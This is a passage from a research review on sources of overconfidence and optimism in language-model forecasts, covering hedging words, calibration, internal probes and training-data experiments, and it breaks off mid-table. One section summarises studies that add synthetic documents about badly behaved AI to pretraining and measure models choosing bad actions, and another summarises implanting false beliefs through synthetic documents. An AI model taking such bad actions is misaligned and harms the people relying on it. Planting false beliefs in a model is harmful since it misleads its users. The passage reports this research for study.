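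**Changing the corpus should change the bias.** This is the most direct test. For prompts that could be either kind of text, the mixture formula predicts that moving from four advance articles per outcome report to four outcome reports per advance article would lower the model's probability from 64% to 46%, if the press reports outcomes evenly. The test is expensive because it requires pretraining several models that differ only in their training text. A cheaper partial substitute is to trace a model's stated confidence back to individual training examples. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) uses this method to test whether that confidence depends on text about the subject or merely on text that expresses confidence.

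**Post-training should not reverse the bias.** If two base models differ in optimism because of their corpora, much of that difference should remain after identical post-training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) provide a way to test this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They trained two base models on each other's instruction data and found that, across 32 cognitive biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. The study measured errors in hypothetical decisions, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number, and did not measure errors in forecasts of real events.

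A reversal would be weaker evidence against imitation than an unbiased base model would be, because heavy post-training could hide a habit learned in pretraining. Post-training also does not always change calibration in the same direction. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested models on sorting users' requests and found that five of eight post-trained models were less calibrated than their base versions and three were more calibrated. A fair test would therefore follow several model families through each stage of training, a comparison that *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) lists as a next step for research on stated confidence.

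## Certainty and hedging in models' wording

Readers have to use words such as "certainly" and "perhaps" to judge how far to trust a model's prose. Models learn these words from web text, where people use them for many purposes besides expressing confidence. Most research on this wording uses factual questions, so it applies to forecasts only by analogy. The main exception is a 2026 study of models answering forecasting questions.

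### How models respond to confident phrases

Much of this research builds on an experiment in *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), by Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto. They gave GPT-3 trivia questions and began each answer with a phrase such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's" for the model to complete. They tried 50 phrases on four sets of questions. On average, GPT-3 got 40% right after phrases of certainty and 47% after phrases of doubt.

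Expressing doubt didn't necessarily help, though. On one set of questions, GPT-3 got 42% right after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's", but 63% with no phrase. Verbs that presuppose the truth of what follows, such as "realize", caused most of the drop in accuracy. On questions about capital cities, accuracy fell to 14% after "We realize it's" but stayed at 100% after many other phrases. GPT-4 was less sensitive to the wording, with 79% right after phrases of certainty and 82% after hedges.

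To look for a cause, Zhou and colleagues counted phrases in the Stack Exchange section of the Pile, a public pretraining corpus. Stack Exchange is a group of question-and-answer sites.

| Phrases | Uses per million words of questions | Uses per million words of answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

People asking for help used the confident phrases more often than people offering it. A model that has learned this pattern might treat "I'm sure it's" as a sign that the next words come from someone who doesn't know the answer. This would fit the earlier argument that a model's output depends on the kind of text the prompt resembles.

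The counts can't show that this pattern caused the errors, because nobody trained a model on text without it. GPT-3 is also older than the Pile, although it probably learned from similar pages. The reported counts cover phrases such as "I'm sure", but verbs like "realize" accounted for most of the loss in accuracy.

The counts also don't show whether the confident writers were wrong. In a sample that the researchers read by hand, writers used "I'm sure" in questions 34 times to admit ignorance or signal that they belonged to a group, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". In answers, they used "I think" 25 times to give polite instructions or corrections. Confident phrases could also have different associations in forecasting, because they come mostly from people who need help on Stack Exchange but from the supposed expert in a newspaper column. A model might therefore learn them as part of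 an expert's style.

Percentages in web text aren't always literal either. Among 100 uses of "100%" that the researchers read, 44 came with a negation, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty. When they put percentages into the trivia prompts, GPT-3 gave the right answer less probability after "100%" than after "90%" in 21 of 28 comparisons. This somewhat weakens the guess that asking for a probability makes a model imitate bettors and forecasting sites, because many of the percentages in its training text are figures of speech.

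A later experiment suggests that a model's size affects how it responds to such words. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) inserted "possibly" or "certainly" into statements of fact, such as where a person died. Expressions of doubt largely failed to change small models' confidence, but the larger models, with up to 12 billion parameters, began to adjust their confidence to match.

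### Why assistants seldom express doubt

All of these experiments put the phrases into the prompt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied the phrases models produce themselves. They gave 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, using 49 different prompts. When they asked only the question, 5% of answers expressed any confidence or doubt, compared with 65% when they also asked the models to express it.

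Across the prompts that asked for reasoning or confidence, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. Answers that expressed certainty were often wrong (47%), but less often than those that expressed doubt (68%), so the wording gave some indication of accuracy.

In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people relied on plain, unhedged statements about 90% of the time, as often as on statements that began with something like "I'm certain". Readers could therefore take an unhedged forecast as confident even if the model was uncertain and merely left out the hedge.

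The researchers traced the confident style to training on human preferences. The base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 expressed doubt more often than certainty, and the versions trained on preferences did the reverse. A version of GPT-3 trained only on example answers still expressed doubt more often, so preference training is the most likely cause. The researchers also tested an open-source reward model, which scored plain statements 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86.

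The reward model's training data suggest that people disliked doubt more than they liked certainty. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%). These gaps are small, and the doubtful answers may have been worse, since people who know less tend to hedge more. Also, neither OpenAI nor Meta used this reward model. The comparison of base and post-trained models is stronger evidence.

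That comparison counts against the simplest version of the web-text explanation, in which assistants sound sure because their pretraining text does. It doesn't rule out an effect on forecasts, because a base model that hedges about trivia could still write confident columns about next year's elections.

Newer models still seldom hedge when they are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. One question asked which tribe Geronimo led, and its incomplete version mentioned only "this chief". The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time when the question was incomplete, and otherwise mostly guessed. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing detail or stated an assumption about it.

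Overall, the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedge was therefore a useful warning, but most wrong answers had none. Given one right and one wrong answer, a reader who picked the more hedged one as wrong, and chose at random when they were equally hedged, would be correct about 56% of the time.

The study's instructions were to answer concisely, and its raters put "likely" in the same category as plain statements. Both choices probably made hedges look rarer.

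### Does "likely" have a stable meaning?

A model could use hedging words in its own way and still be informative. If it said "perhaps" whenever it was 80% confident, readers could learn what it meant by the word. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this possibility in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, using 11 sets of questions and 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

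To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, the researchers had the model answer the same question several more times and took the share of new answers that didn't contradict the sentence. They then averaged this confidence over every sentence containing a given word. For GPT-5, a word's average on one set of questions predicted the confidence of other sentences from that set with a typical error of 11 percentage points. On different sets of questions, the error rose to 26 points. What GPT-5 means by "likely" in trivia is therefore a poor guide to what it means by the word elsewhere.

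Most models ranked expressions in a fairly consistent order across the sets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between rankings was 0.86 with unhedged sentences included as a category and 0.39 without them. For the largest Qwen model tested, it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Readers may therefore learn little about a model's confidence from whether it writes "likely" or "possibly".

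Asking a model the same question repeatedly measures how consistent its answers are, not how accurate they are. A model that had learned the same mistaken consensus from thousands of articles could repeat it every time, so this method would rate its confidence as high and would not flag an unhedged forecast.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared confidence with correctness in 23 versions of open models across seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that models gave to the answer letters were the best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling, hedging words and, last, stated percentages. In a smaller check without answer options, hedging words were slightly better calibrated than the probabilities of the answer's tokens, but both were poorly calibrated, with expected calibration errors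 of 0.49 and 0.54 respectively.

These errors depend partly on how people read the words. Native speakers gave each phrase a lower and an upper probability, and the English speakers' ranges averaged 23 percentage points. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least certain phrases higher probabilities than speakers of most other languages did, and Japanese speakers gave the most certain ones lower probabilities. Scoring a model's "likely" as exactly 70% would hide this variation.

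### Reading confidence from inside a forecaster

If a model's words and stated percentages are unreliable, its internal state might be a better guide. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this on forecasting questions in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They mainly studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained with reinforcement learning to forecast. It receives a question and some news articles, writes out its reasoning, and gives a short answer with a probability that the answer is right.

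The researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict from these activations whether each answer would turn out right. The probe didn't change the model. The researchers repeated the experiment on two general-purpose GLM models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

| Model | ECE of the stated probability | ECE of the probe |
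|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 |

Eternis-Forecaster's stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 50% and overconfident above it. Answers assigned a probability of about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those assigned about 75% were right 44% of the time.

The results for Eternis-Forecaster support a weaker claim than the paper's title, which suggests that forecasters know things they don't say. Given one right and one wrong answer, the probe and the stated probability each gave the right one the higher score about 76% of the time, so the probe was no better at identifying which forecasts would fail. Its advantage was that it had learned from resolved questions how often the model was right. A simple correction to the stated probabilities that replaced 93% with 70% and 75% with 44% might have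 worked about as well. When the researchers corrected another model's stated confidence this way on mathematics problems, its ECE was 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143.

GLM-4.5-Air is a better example of unstated knowledge. Its probe favoured the right answer in 78% of such pairs, compared with 69% for its stated probability. The probe still had an advantage after the researchers removed cases in which the reasoning had already revealed the probability. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the advantage that remained after a similar check could have been due to chance.

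If a model's "belief" means the information inside it that predicts whether its answer is right, then GLM-4.5-Air's reports leave out part of its beliefs. Eternis-Forecaster's reports contain about as much of this information as the probe found, but put it on the wrong scale. An overconfident number is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned false things about the world from web text, because the error may occur when the model turns what it has learned into a percentage.

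The reasoning a model writes before a forecast can also mislead. When the researchers made a larger version of Eternis-Forecaster answer immediately, it stated nearly the same confidence as after reasoning, and it gave its usual answer on 67% of the questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

In another test, they removed one news article at a time from the smaller model's prompt. In 460 cases this moved the stated probability by more than five points, but in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. The model disclosed the influence of articles more often when the researchers had made them up. On 81% of questions, the fake article affected the model's forecast and the model mentioned the article. So a "however" in the reasoning might describe a doubt that had little effect on the forecast.

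### Could anyone check a model's unprompted forecasts?

Forecasting tests that require a number can't detect vague wording, and no published study appears to measure how often models make predictions specific enough to check when not asked for them. The claim that models have learned to hedge so that no outcome could count against them therefore appears untested.

Counting hedging words shows how cautious a text sounds, but not whether its predictions can be checked. *AI Analyst* (2025) counts words such as "potentially" in market reports written by models. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) uses a more balanced measure for the written justifications of inflation forecasts. It subtracts the number of certainty words from the number of hedging words and divides by the length of the text. But the hedging words include "range of", so "inflation will be in the range of 2% to 3% in December" would count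 as uncertain, though it is easy to check. "Inflation will remain a challenge" contains no word from either list, though no outcome would clearly refute it.

The closest evidence concerns proposals for scientific experiments. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a DeepSeek model to propose changes to machine-learning experiments and checked each proposal for six elements, including a direction, a numerical target and a result that would prove it wrong. None of 60 ordinary proposals contained all six, but 59 of 60 did when the prompt supplied a form with the six fields. In a second experiment, the model wrote all its proposals as free text. All six elements appeared in 1 of 144 proposals when the prompt didn't ask for them and in 20 of 144 when it did.

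This suggests that models often leave out testable details unless asked. But six elements is a demanding standard, and a proposal could omit one and still be easy to check. Being more specific didn't make the model more accurate either. In the first experiment, it predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 60% of the ordinary proposals that stated one and in 58% of the forms. Its 80% ranges on the forms contained the result in only 33 of 59 cases, so the precise predictions were overconfident.

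A direct test of forecasts would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could choose 200 current topics and ask a model an open question about each, such as "What do you expect to happen to the ceasefire?", without mentioning dates or probabilities. Some topics should involve announced plans. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the answer was almost always No for questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months. A model that confidently repeats announcements should do badly on these topics.

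Two people who don't know where each text came from would then mark every prediction on a scoring sheet. They could separate predictions from background by adapting the categories in *Decision Models for Financial NLP* (2026), which distinguish company-specific forecasts from generic warnings that would fit almost any company. The sheet would have a column for each part of a resolvable prediction and one for commitment, which is whether any outcome would count against the prediction as worded.

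| Invented prediction | Event | Deadline | Test | Commitment | Can be scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tensions will remain high." | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| "The ceasefire will hold through September." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "A soldier could die in cross-border fire by 30 September." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "A soldier will probably die in cross-border fire by 30 September." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

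The second prediction has no test because readers could disagree about whether one skirmish ends a ceasefire. The third fails only because of "could". Writers of ordinary prose rarely name the source that will settle a question, so a prediction should pass the test column if reasonable readers would judge its outcome the same way. Some cases will still be difficult. For *AFaCTA* (2024), which concerns factual claims in political speeches, experts had to debate whether some statements were specific enough for fact-checkers to verify.

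To find out where any vagueness comes from, researchers would use the same sheet to score newspaper columns, a base model's columns on the same topics, and answers from the model's post-trained version. They would also have the post-trained version write columns, since answers to questions differ from columns in other ways. If the base model's columns were about as vague as the human ones, that would support the explanation that models imitate vague writing. If the post-trained version was much vaguer than both, post-training would be the more likely cause. With 200 texts in each group, an estimate that 30% contain a resolvable prediction would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the test could detect large differences but not small ones.

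The researchers should also ask the models for checkable predictions on the same topics. If the models produced these easily, they would be vague by default, not because they can't be specific.

The resolvable predictions could be given Brier scores once their deadlines passed. Words such as "probably" would first have to be converted to probabilities, and *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) draws on a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 such expressions. Brier scoring would also catch a model that evades questions by answering 50% to everything, since those answers would pass the scoring sheet but get a mediocre Brier score. The score should always be reported with the share of predictions that nobody could check, because a model could otherwise improve its score by being specific only about easy questions.

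## Experiments that change the training text

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have varied the amount of punditry in a pretraining corpus or traced a model's overconfident forecasts to particular predictions in its training text. Researchers have used both methods to study other kinds of model output, though. A few have also trained models entirely on old books and newspapers, so people can ask the models about later events that are mostly absent from that text.

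### Tracing stated confidence to its sources

Data attribution estimates which training examples most affected a given output. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* applies it to the probabilities that open models attach to their answers to factual questions. For each answer, the researchers retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the model's reply. They then estimated how training on each text would change the model, and compared this with the estimated change from training on the model's own exchange. They credited a text with more influence when the two changes were more similar.

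In paired comparisons, text about the subject had more influence than text that merely talks about confidence 59% of the time for OLMo2-7B and 54% for the older OLMo-7B, but only 44% for the larger OLMo2-13B. The largest model's stated confidence therefore seems to depend slightly more on text that merely talks about confidence. This fits the imitation argument, but the researchers didn't retrain any model without the influential texts, and they warn that such influence estimates sometimes predict the effects of retraining poorly. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution is mainly useful for explaining a model's behaviour, and that the most influential past examples need not be the best ones to train on next. Similarly, identifying the columns behind a bad forecast wouldn't show whether deleting them would improve the next forecast.

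### Adding and removing text about AI

The closest controlled experiment measured how models behave rather than what they predict. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about misbehaving AI makes a model more likely to misbehave. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. One model received ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining documents, and replaced it with other documents from the corpus. The remaining two received ordinary text plus synthetic articles, papers and stories, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

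The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with a good and a bad action to choose from. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios but not the other 1,503.

| Training text | Bad actions, covered scenarios | Bad actions, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
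| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about bad behaviour had a small effect, which didn't extend to the other scenarios. Each question appeared with its answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score 50%. The 45% and 51% are close to that. The falls to 31% and 9% are harder to dismiss, although the researchers trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

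Filtering is the better analogy for removing punditry, because it took out text that people had written. But the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI, so the improvement may not come only from removing gloomy text. Adding good examples worked much better than filtering. If the same is true of forecasting, adding forecasts with good track records might help a model more than deleting bad ones.

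Part of the effect survived post-training. After identical training on example answers and preferences, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. However, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so the harmful effect didn't last. The forum version of *Alignment Pretraining* adds that further training on harmless material moved models back towards the rates of bad actions they had before post-training, which suggests that post-training may hide a tendency without removing it.

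The effect also faded in a test closer to commercial practice. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported results for a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about good behaviour, a second on the same amount about bad behaviour, and a third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

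On Tice and colleagues' own scenarios, the three models came out in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On most of the chat tests, the model trained on good documents and the one trained on bad documents behaved similarly, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on the topic at all may have mattered more than how the AI in the documents behaved. When the models carried out tasks as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

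OpenAI added the documents only after pretraining, so these results don't rule out a larger effect from documents spread throughout pretraining. The results do suggest that a study of punditry should include test questions unlike the predictions it adds to or removes from the training text.

### Why forecasts may respond differently

In Tice and colleagues' scenarios, no outside fact determines what an AI assistant will choose. A model trained on text that describes assistants as well-behaved can make the description true of itself by behaving well. A columnist's prediction that a product will ship on time doesn't affect whether it does, and later reports in the same corpus may contradict the prediction. The synthetic documents also described the role that the model was about to play, whereas there is less reason to expect a model asked for a probability to write like a newspaper columnist.

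*Believe It or Not* (2025) describes experiments that implanted false facts in models by training them on synthetic documents. This worked best when the documents agreed with one another and stated the facts directly. Realism mattered much less, and the apparent credibility of the source made little difference. A prediction repeated across many unreliable blogs might therefore affect a model about as much as the same prediction in respected newspapers. But pundits often contradict one another, and overconfidence is a habit found across thousands of claims, so models may not learn it in the same way as a single false fact.

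The scores also measure different things. Tice and colleagues counted choices, whereas a study of overconfidence needs to detect changes in a model's stated probabilities. The probability a model states for its preferred answer could rise from 60% to 95% without changing any of its choices, and their test would miss the increase.

### Models trained only on old text

The largest model trained only on old text is talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released in 2026 (The Decoder, *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*). It has 13 billion parameters, and they trained it on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, patents and other text from before 1931. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, mostly scanned books from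 Harvard's libraries.

To check what such models know, researchers measure how improbable they find descriptions of historical events. If $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability that a model gives to the description $x$, including its year, then its surprise in bits per byte is

$$\text{BPB}(x) = \frac{-\ln \hat{p}(x)}{\ln 2 \times \text{length of } x \text{ in bytes}}.$$

A byte is roughly one letter of English. Dividing the surprise by length lets researchers compare long and short descriptions. If a 100-byte description has a probability of $2^{-120}$, the surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. At 1.3 bits per byte, the same description would be about a thousand times less probable.

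Luo and colleagues tried this on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. For the models trained on old text, surprise began to rise around their cutoffs, while for Llama 3.1, a modern model, it stayed roughly flat. The developers of talkie ran a similar test on nearly 5,000 events. Surprise rose sharply for events after 1930, peaked for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

This shows that the cutoffs mostly worked, but it is weak evidence about forecasting. The tests include only events that happened, and a description can be surprising because of its vocabulary. Wording clearly affects these models' performance. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of common sense in older prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while that of a modern Qwen model fell from 66% to 54%. A better test of forecasting would compare each event with a plausible alternative described in similar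 words, such as Germany invading Poland in 1939 and Germany signing a treaty with Poland that year.

Claims about talkie's ability to forecast need this kind of evidence. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* complains that the developers say the model has predictive abilities without giving other researchers enough evidence to reproduce their experiment.

### Inherited outlook or plain ignorance?

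The Decoder reports talkie's answer to a question about a second world war: none was coming because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but there were "smouldering animosities" in Europe and a spark could start a fire at any moment. The answer combines a confident "no" with enough hedging to seem right if war came. This is only one exchange, however. The developers also used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's answers during post-training, so the style may come from Claude as well as from the writers of the 1920s.

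The model's wrong forecast about the Second World War isn't evidence of bias. The model might have picked up the hopes for peace in its training text, but that text also included no news from the nine years before the war, and a careful forecaster in 1930 could reasonably have thought another world war unlikely.

The model's predictions for 2026 are better evidence of an inherited outlook. It predicted that steamships would link London and New York in ten days, although the fastest liners were already crossing the Atlantic in about five days by 1930. A lack of information about later years can't explain this error. The likely reason is that much of talkie's training text was older. Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) notes that the model didn't learn solely from texts of 1930, which is only the cutoff. A modern model could likewise repeat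 expectations that were already out of date at its cutoff.

Adding newspaper reports from the 1930s to talkie's prompt could separate the two explanations. If its probability of war was too low because it lacked the news, the reports should raise it. If it inherited a belief that war had become unthinkable, the probability should stay too low even with the reports. Researchers could also put the same question to Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and see at which cutoff the forecasts change.

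Either test would need many questions. It would also need a sensible baseline, because a model that hasn't seen an outcome may not guess at random. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) raises this problem for models that read central-bank statements. A model with no news of the outcomes might always answer "no", and would then seem to have foresight if most of the correct answers were "no".

Another difficulty is that later facts can leak into the training text. According to The Decoder, talkie's training text included information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations. Old books can contain later prefaces and footnotes, and library catalogues sometimes give the wrong date. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a similar error, in which a long-running publication was dated by its first year. Leakage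 can't explain talkie's answer about the war, since it would have made "yes" more likely, but it could make other forecasts look better than they are.

Recall tests provide only limited evidence that no later text leaked into a model's training data. One version of TypewriterLM correctly described and dated only 0.1% of events after its cutoff, but it did so for only 6.2% of earlier events. A model that recalls so little of what it was meant to learn will also seldom recall leaked facts, though those facts might still shift its probabilities.

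For comparison, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page offers a model with the same design and training compute, trained on modern web text. Comparing the two can't isolate the effect of punditry, because their training texts differ in almost everything else, including vocabulary and scan quality. Scanning errors alone can have a large effect. In the developers' experiments, training on text from standard scanning software gave only 30% of the performance of training on text transcribed by people.

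### The missing experiment

A direct test of punditry's effect would use corpora from the same period that differ only in how they treat forecasts. Researchers would use a model to find the unscored predictions published before a chosen cutoff and check a sample by hand. They would then make at least four versions of the corpus.

| Version | Unscored forecasts | Notes on what happened |
|---|---|---|
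| Kept | Left in | None |
| Removed | Replaced with other text on the same topics | None |
| Paired | Left in | Directly after each forecast |
| Separated | Left in | Elsewhere in the corpus |

The separated version is needed because outcome notes also teach the model facts. If training on the paired version led to better forecasts than training on the separated one, the model would have benefited from seeing predictions next to their results. If the two did equally well, the extra facts would be enough to explain any improvement over the kept version.

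Removing forecasts also removes a lot of confident prose, so a fifth version should keep the forecasts but omit a similar amount of confident opinion about the past and present. Researchers should not choose which forecasts to remove by their tone. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) found that skilled forecasters express more uncertainty and that a program can identify them from their language alone. A filter based on tone would remove both bad forecasting and confident writing, and researchers couldn't tell which had mattered.

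The notes could cover only outcomes known before the cutoff. A modern model writing them freely could leak later knowledge, so researchers might borrow a rule from Luo and colleagues, who limited their training answers to words from the source passage and a short list of common function words. Researchers should also search the corpus for late material instead of trusting its official cutoff. *Reading or Remembering?* found that OLMo-2's text from the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee ended in November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff.

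The test questions would concern events after the cutoff, with equal numbers of good and bad outcomes. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to generate such questions automatically from dated news. The main explanations predict different results.

| Comparison | Models copy forecasters' habits | Models lack facts about outcomes | Post-training causes overconfidence |
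|---|---|---|---|
| Removed and kept, base models | Removed is less overconfident | Little difference | Neither is very overconfident |
| Paired and separated, base models | Paired is better calibrated | Both improve on kept by about as much | Neither is very overconfident |
| All versions after the same post-training | Some differences remain | Some differences remain | All become similarly overconfident |

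Some evidence suggests that shared post-training can blur differences learned in pretraining. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes models with different cutoffs that all received further training on the same pre-1999 material. In a financial prediction task, the model from the right period had a smaller advantage than in an earlier study. The researchers suspect that the shared training diluted what each model had learned from its era.

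Calibration and discrimination would need separate scores, because the Brier score could stay the same while both changed. Columns contain information about plans and expert opinion, so removing them might make a model less overconfident but also worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

About a thousand independent questions should be enough to detect a fairly large effect. If one model forecasts 90% and another forecasts 80% for events that happen 70% of the time, their expected Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.22, a difference of 0.03. With a thousand questions, the standard error of that difference is about 0.003. Variation between training runs is probably a bigger problem, so researchers should train each version several times.

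Cost is the main obstacle. Training each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a type of AI chip. Five versions with three runs each would take 300,000 hours, or $600,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Changing only the last stage of training would be much cheaper. When Tice and colleagues added documents about good behaviour only in the final 1% of base-model training, the model took bad actions 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they added the documents throughout. A late change could test the effect of adding outcome notes, but not of removing forecasts, because the model would already have been trained on them.

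## Overconfidence and optimism before and after post-training

Many developers publish both a base model and the assistant they made from it. The two share the same pretraining, so a bias already present in the base model can't have come from post-training. If only the assistant shows the bias, post-training probably contributed to it. Comparing such pairs also takes far less compute than pretraining several models on different text. Comparisons on exam questions suggest that post-training is the main source of overconfidence. The evidence on optimism is much weaker, because the main study of it used a score that doesn't measure optimism.

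### Calibration on exam questions

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested six models before and after post-training, using a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The researchers measured a model's confidence in an answer as the probability it gave to that answer's letter.

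They ran each post-trained model twice. One run used the same plain prompt as the base model, which isolates the effect of post-training. The other used the chat format, which marks the question as a user's message and the answer as the assistant's.

| Version (average of six models) | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
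| Post-trained, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but tripled the average ECE. The Brier score also got worse, so the loss of calibration outweighed the gain in accuracy. The chat format slightly increased both accuracy and miscalibration.

ECE rose in all six pairs, but by very different amounts. In the chat format, the larger Llama model went from 0.057 to 0.109 and the smaller Gemma model from 0.062 to 0.421. That Gemma model got 42% of the questions wrong, so its ECE is about what it would be if the model gave nearly 100% to every answer it chose. (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe scoring all four options, but Gemma's Brier score of 0.42 is higher than that method could produce at its accuracy. The figures probably cover only the chosen answers.)

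*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4 report for the earlier finding that post-training harms calibration even when accuracy improves.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B to find which training stage causes miscalibration: the base model, a version trained on example answers, and a version trained further to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. Only the version with preference training was significantly miscalibrated. They attribute this to the fact that pretraining and training on examples both use a proper score, while this kind of preference training doesn't. Zhou and colleagues' study of hedging also pointed to preference training. But *BaseCal* (2026) cites research that found overconfidence after training on examples as well as after preference training, so preference training may not be the only cause.

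Base models aren't always well calibrated either. In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests on mathematics problems, base models were underconfident when they reasoned before answering.

The results also differ when the model has to state a percentage, as it usually does in a forecast. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence in each of the four answers separately, from 0% to 100%. The average ECE was 0.61 for post-trained models in the chat format, but already 0.39 for base models. Only a quarter of the answers were right, so underconfidence could account for at most 0.25 of the 0.39.

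The base models had better information than they expressed in their percentages, since their average ECE was only 0.10 when the researchers asked whether an answer was correct and measured the probability of the word "true". In writing those percentages, the models may have imitated how loosely people use them, or they may not have understood what the number was for. These tests can't rule out the first explanation, which would make pretraining text partly responsible for overconfident forecasts.

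These are all exam questions with known answers, so overconfidence about future events needs separate evidence from forecasting benchmarks.

### Paired questions about success and failure

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to measure optimism without waiting for outcomes. They wrote 60 short scenarios about exams, businesses, everyday tasks, health habits, public policy and projects at work. In one, a student has attended most classes but finds some topics unfamiliar. One question asks for the probability that the student passes, and a separate question asks for the probability that the student doesn't. The scenarios are invented, so neither question has a correct answer, but the two probabilities should add up to 100%. Cho and Koshiyama define a score called Skew, in percentage points:

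$$\text{Skew} = P(\text{success}) - \bigl(100 - P(\text{failure})\bigr).$$

A positive Skew counts as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. By this measure, 14 of 16 models from eight developers were optimistic, with scores from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), were pessimistic. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1.

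When a scenario stated the probability, such as a 25% admission rate, the models repeated it and Skew was zero. Scores varied more between models than between languages, with standard deviations of 7.2 and 1.5 points across 17 models and six languages.

Cho and Koshiyama then compared the base and post-trained versions of eleven models.

| Model | Skew, base | Skew, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
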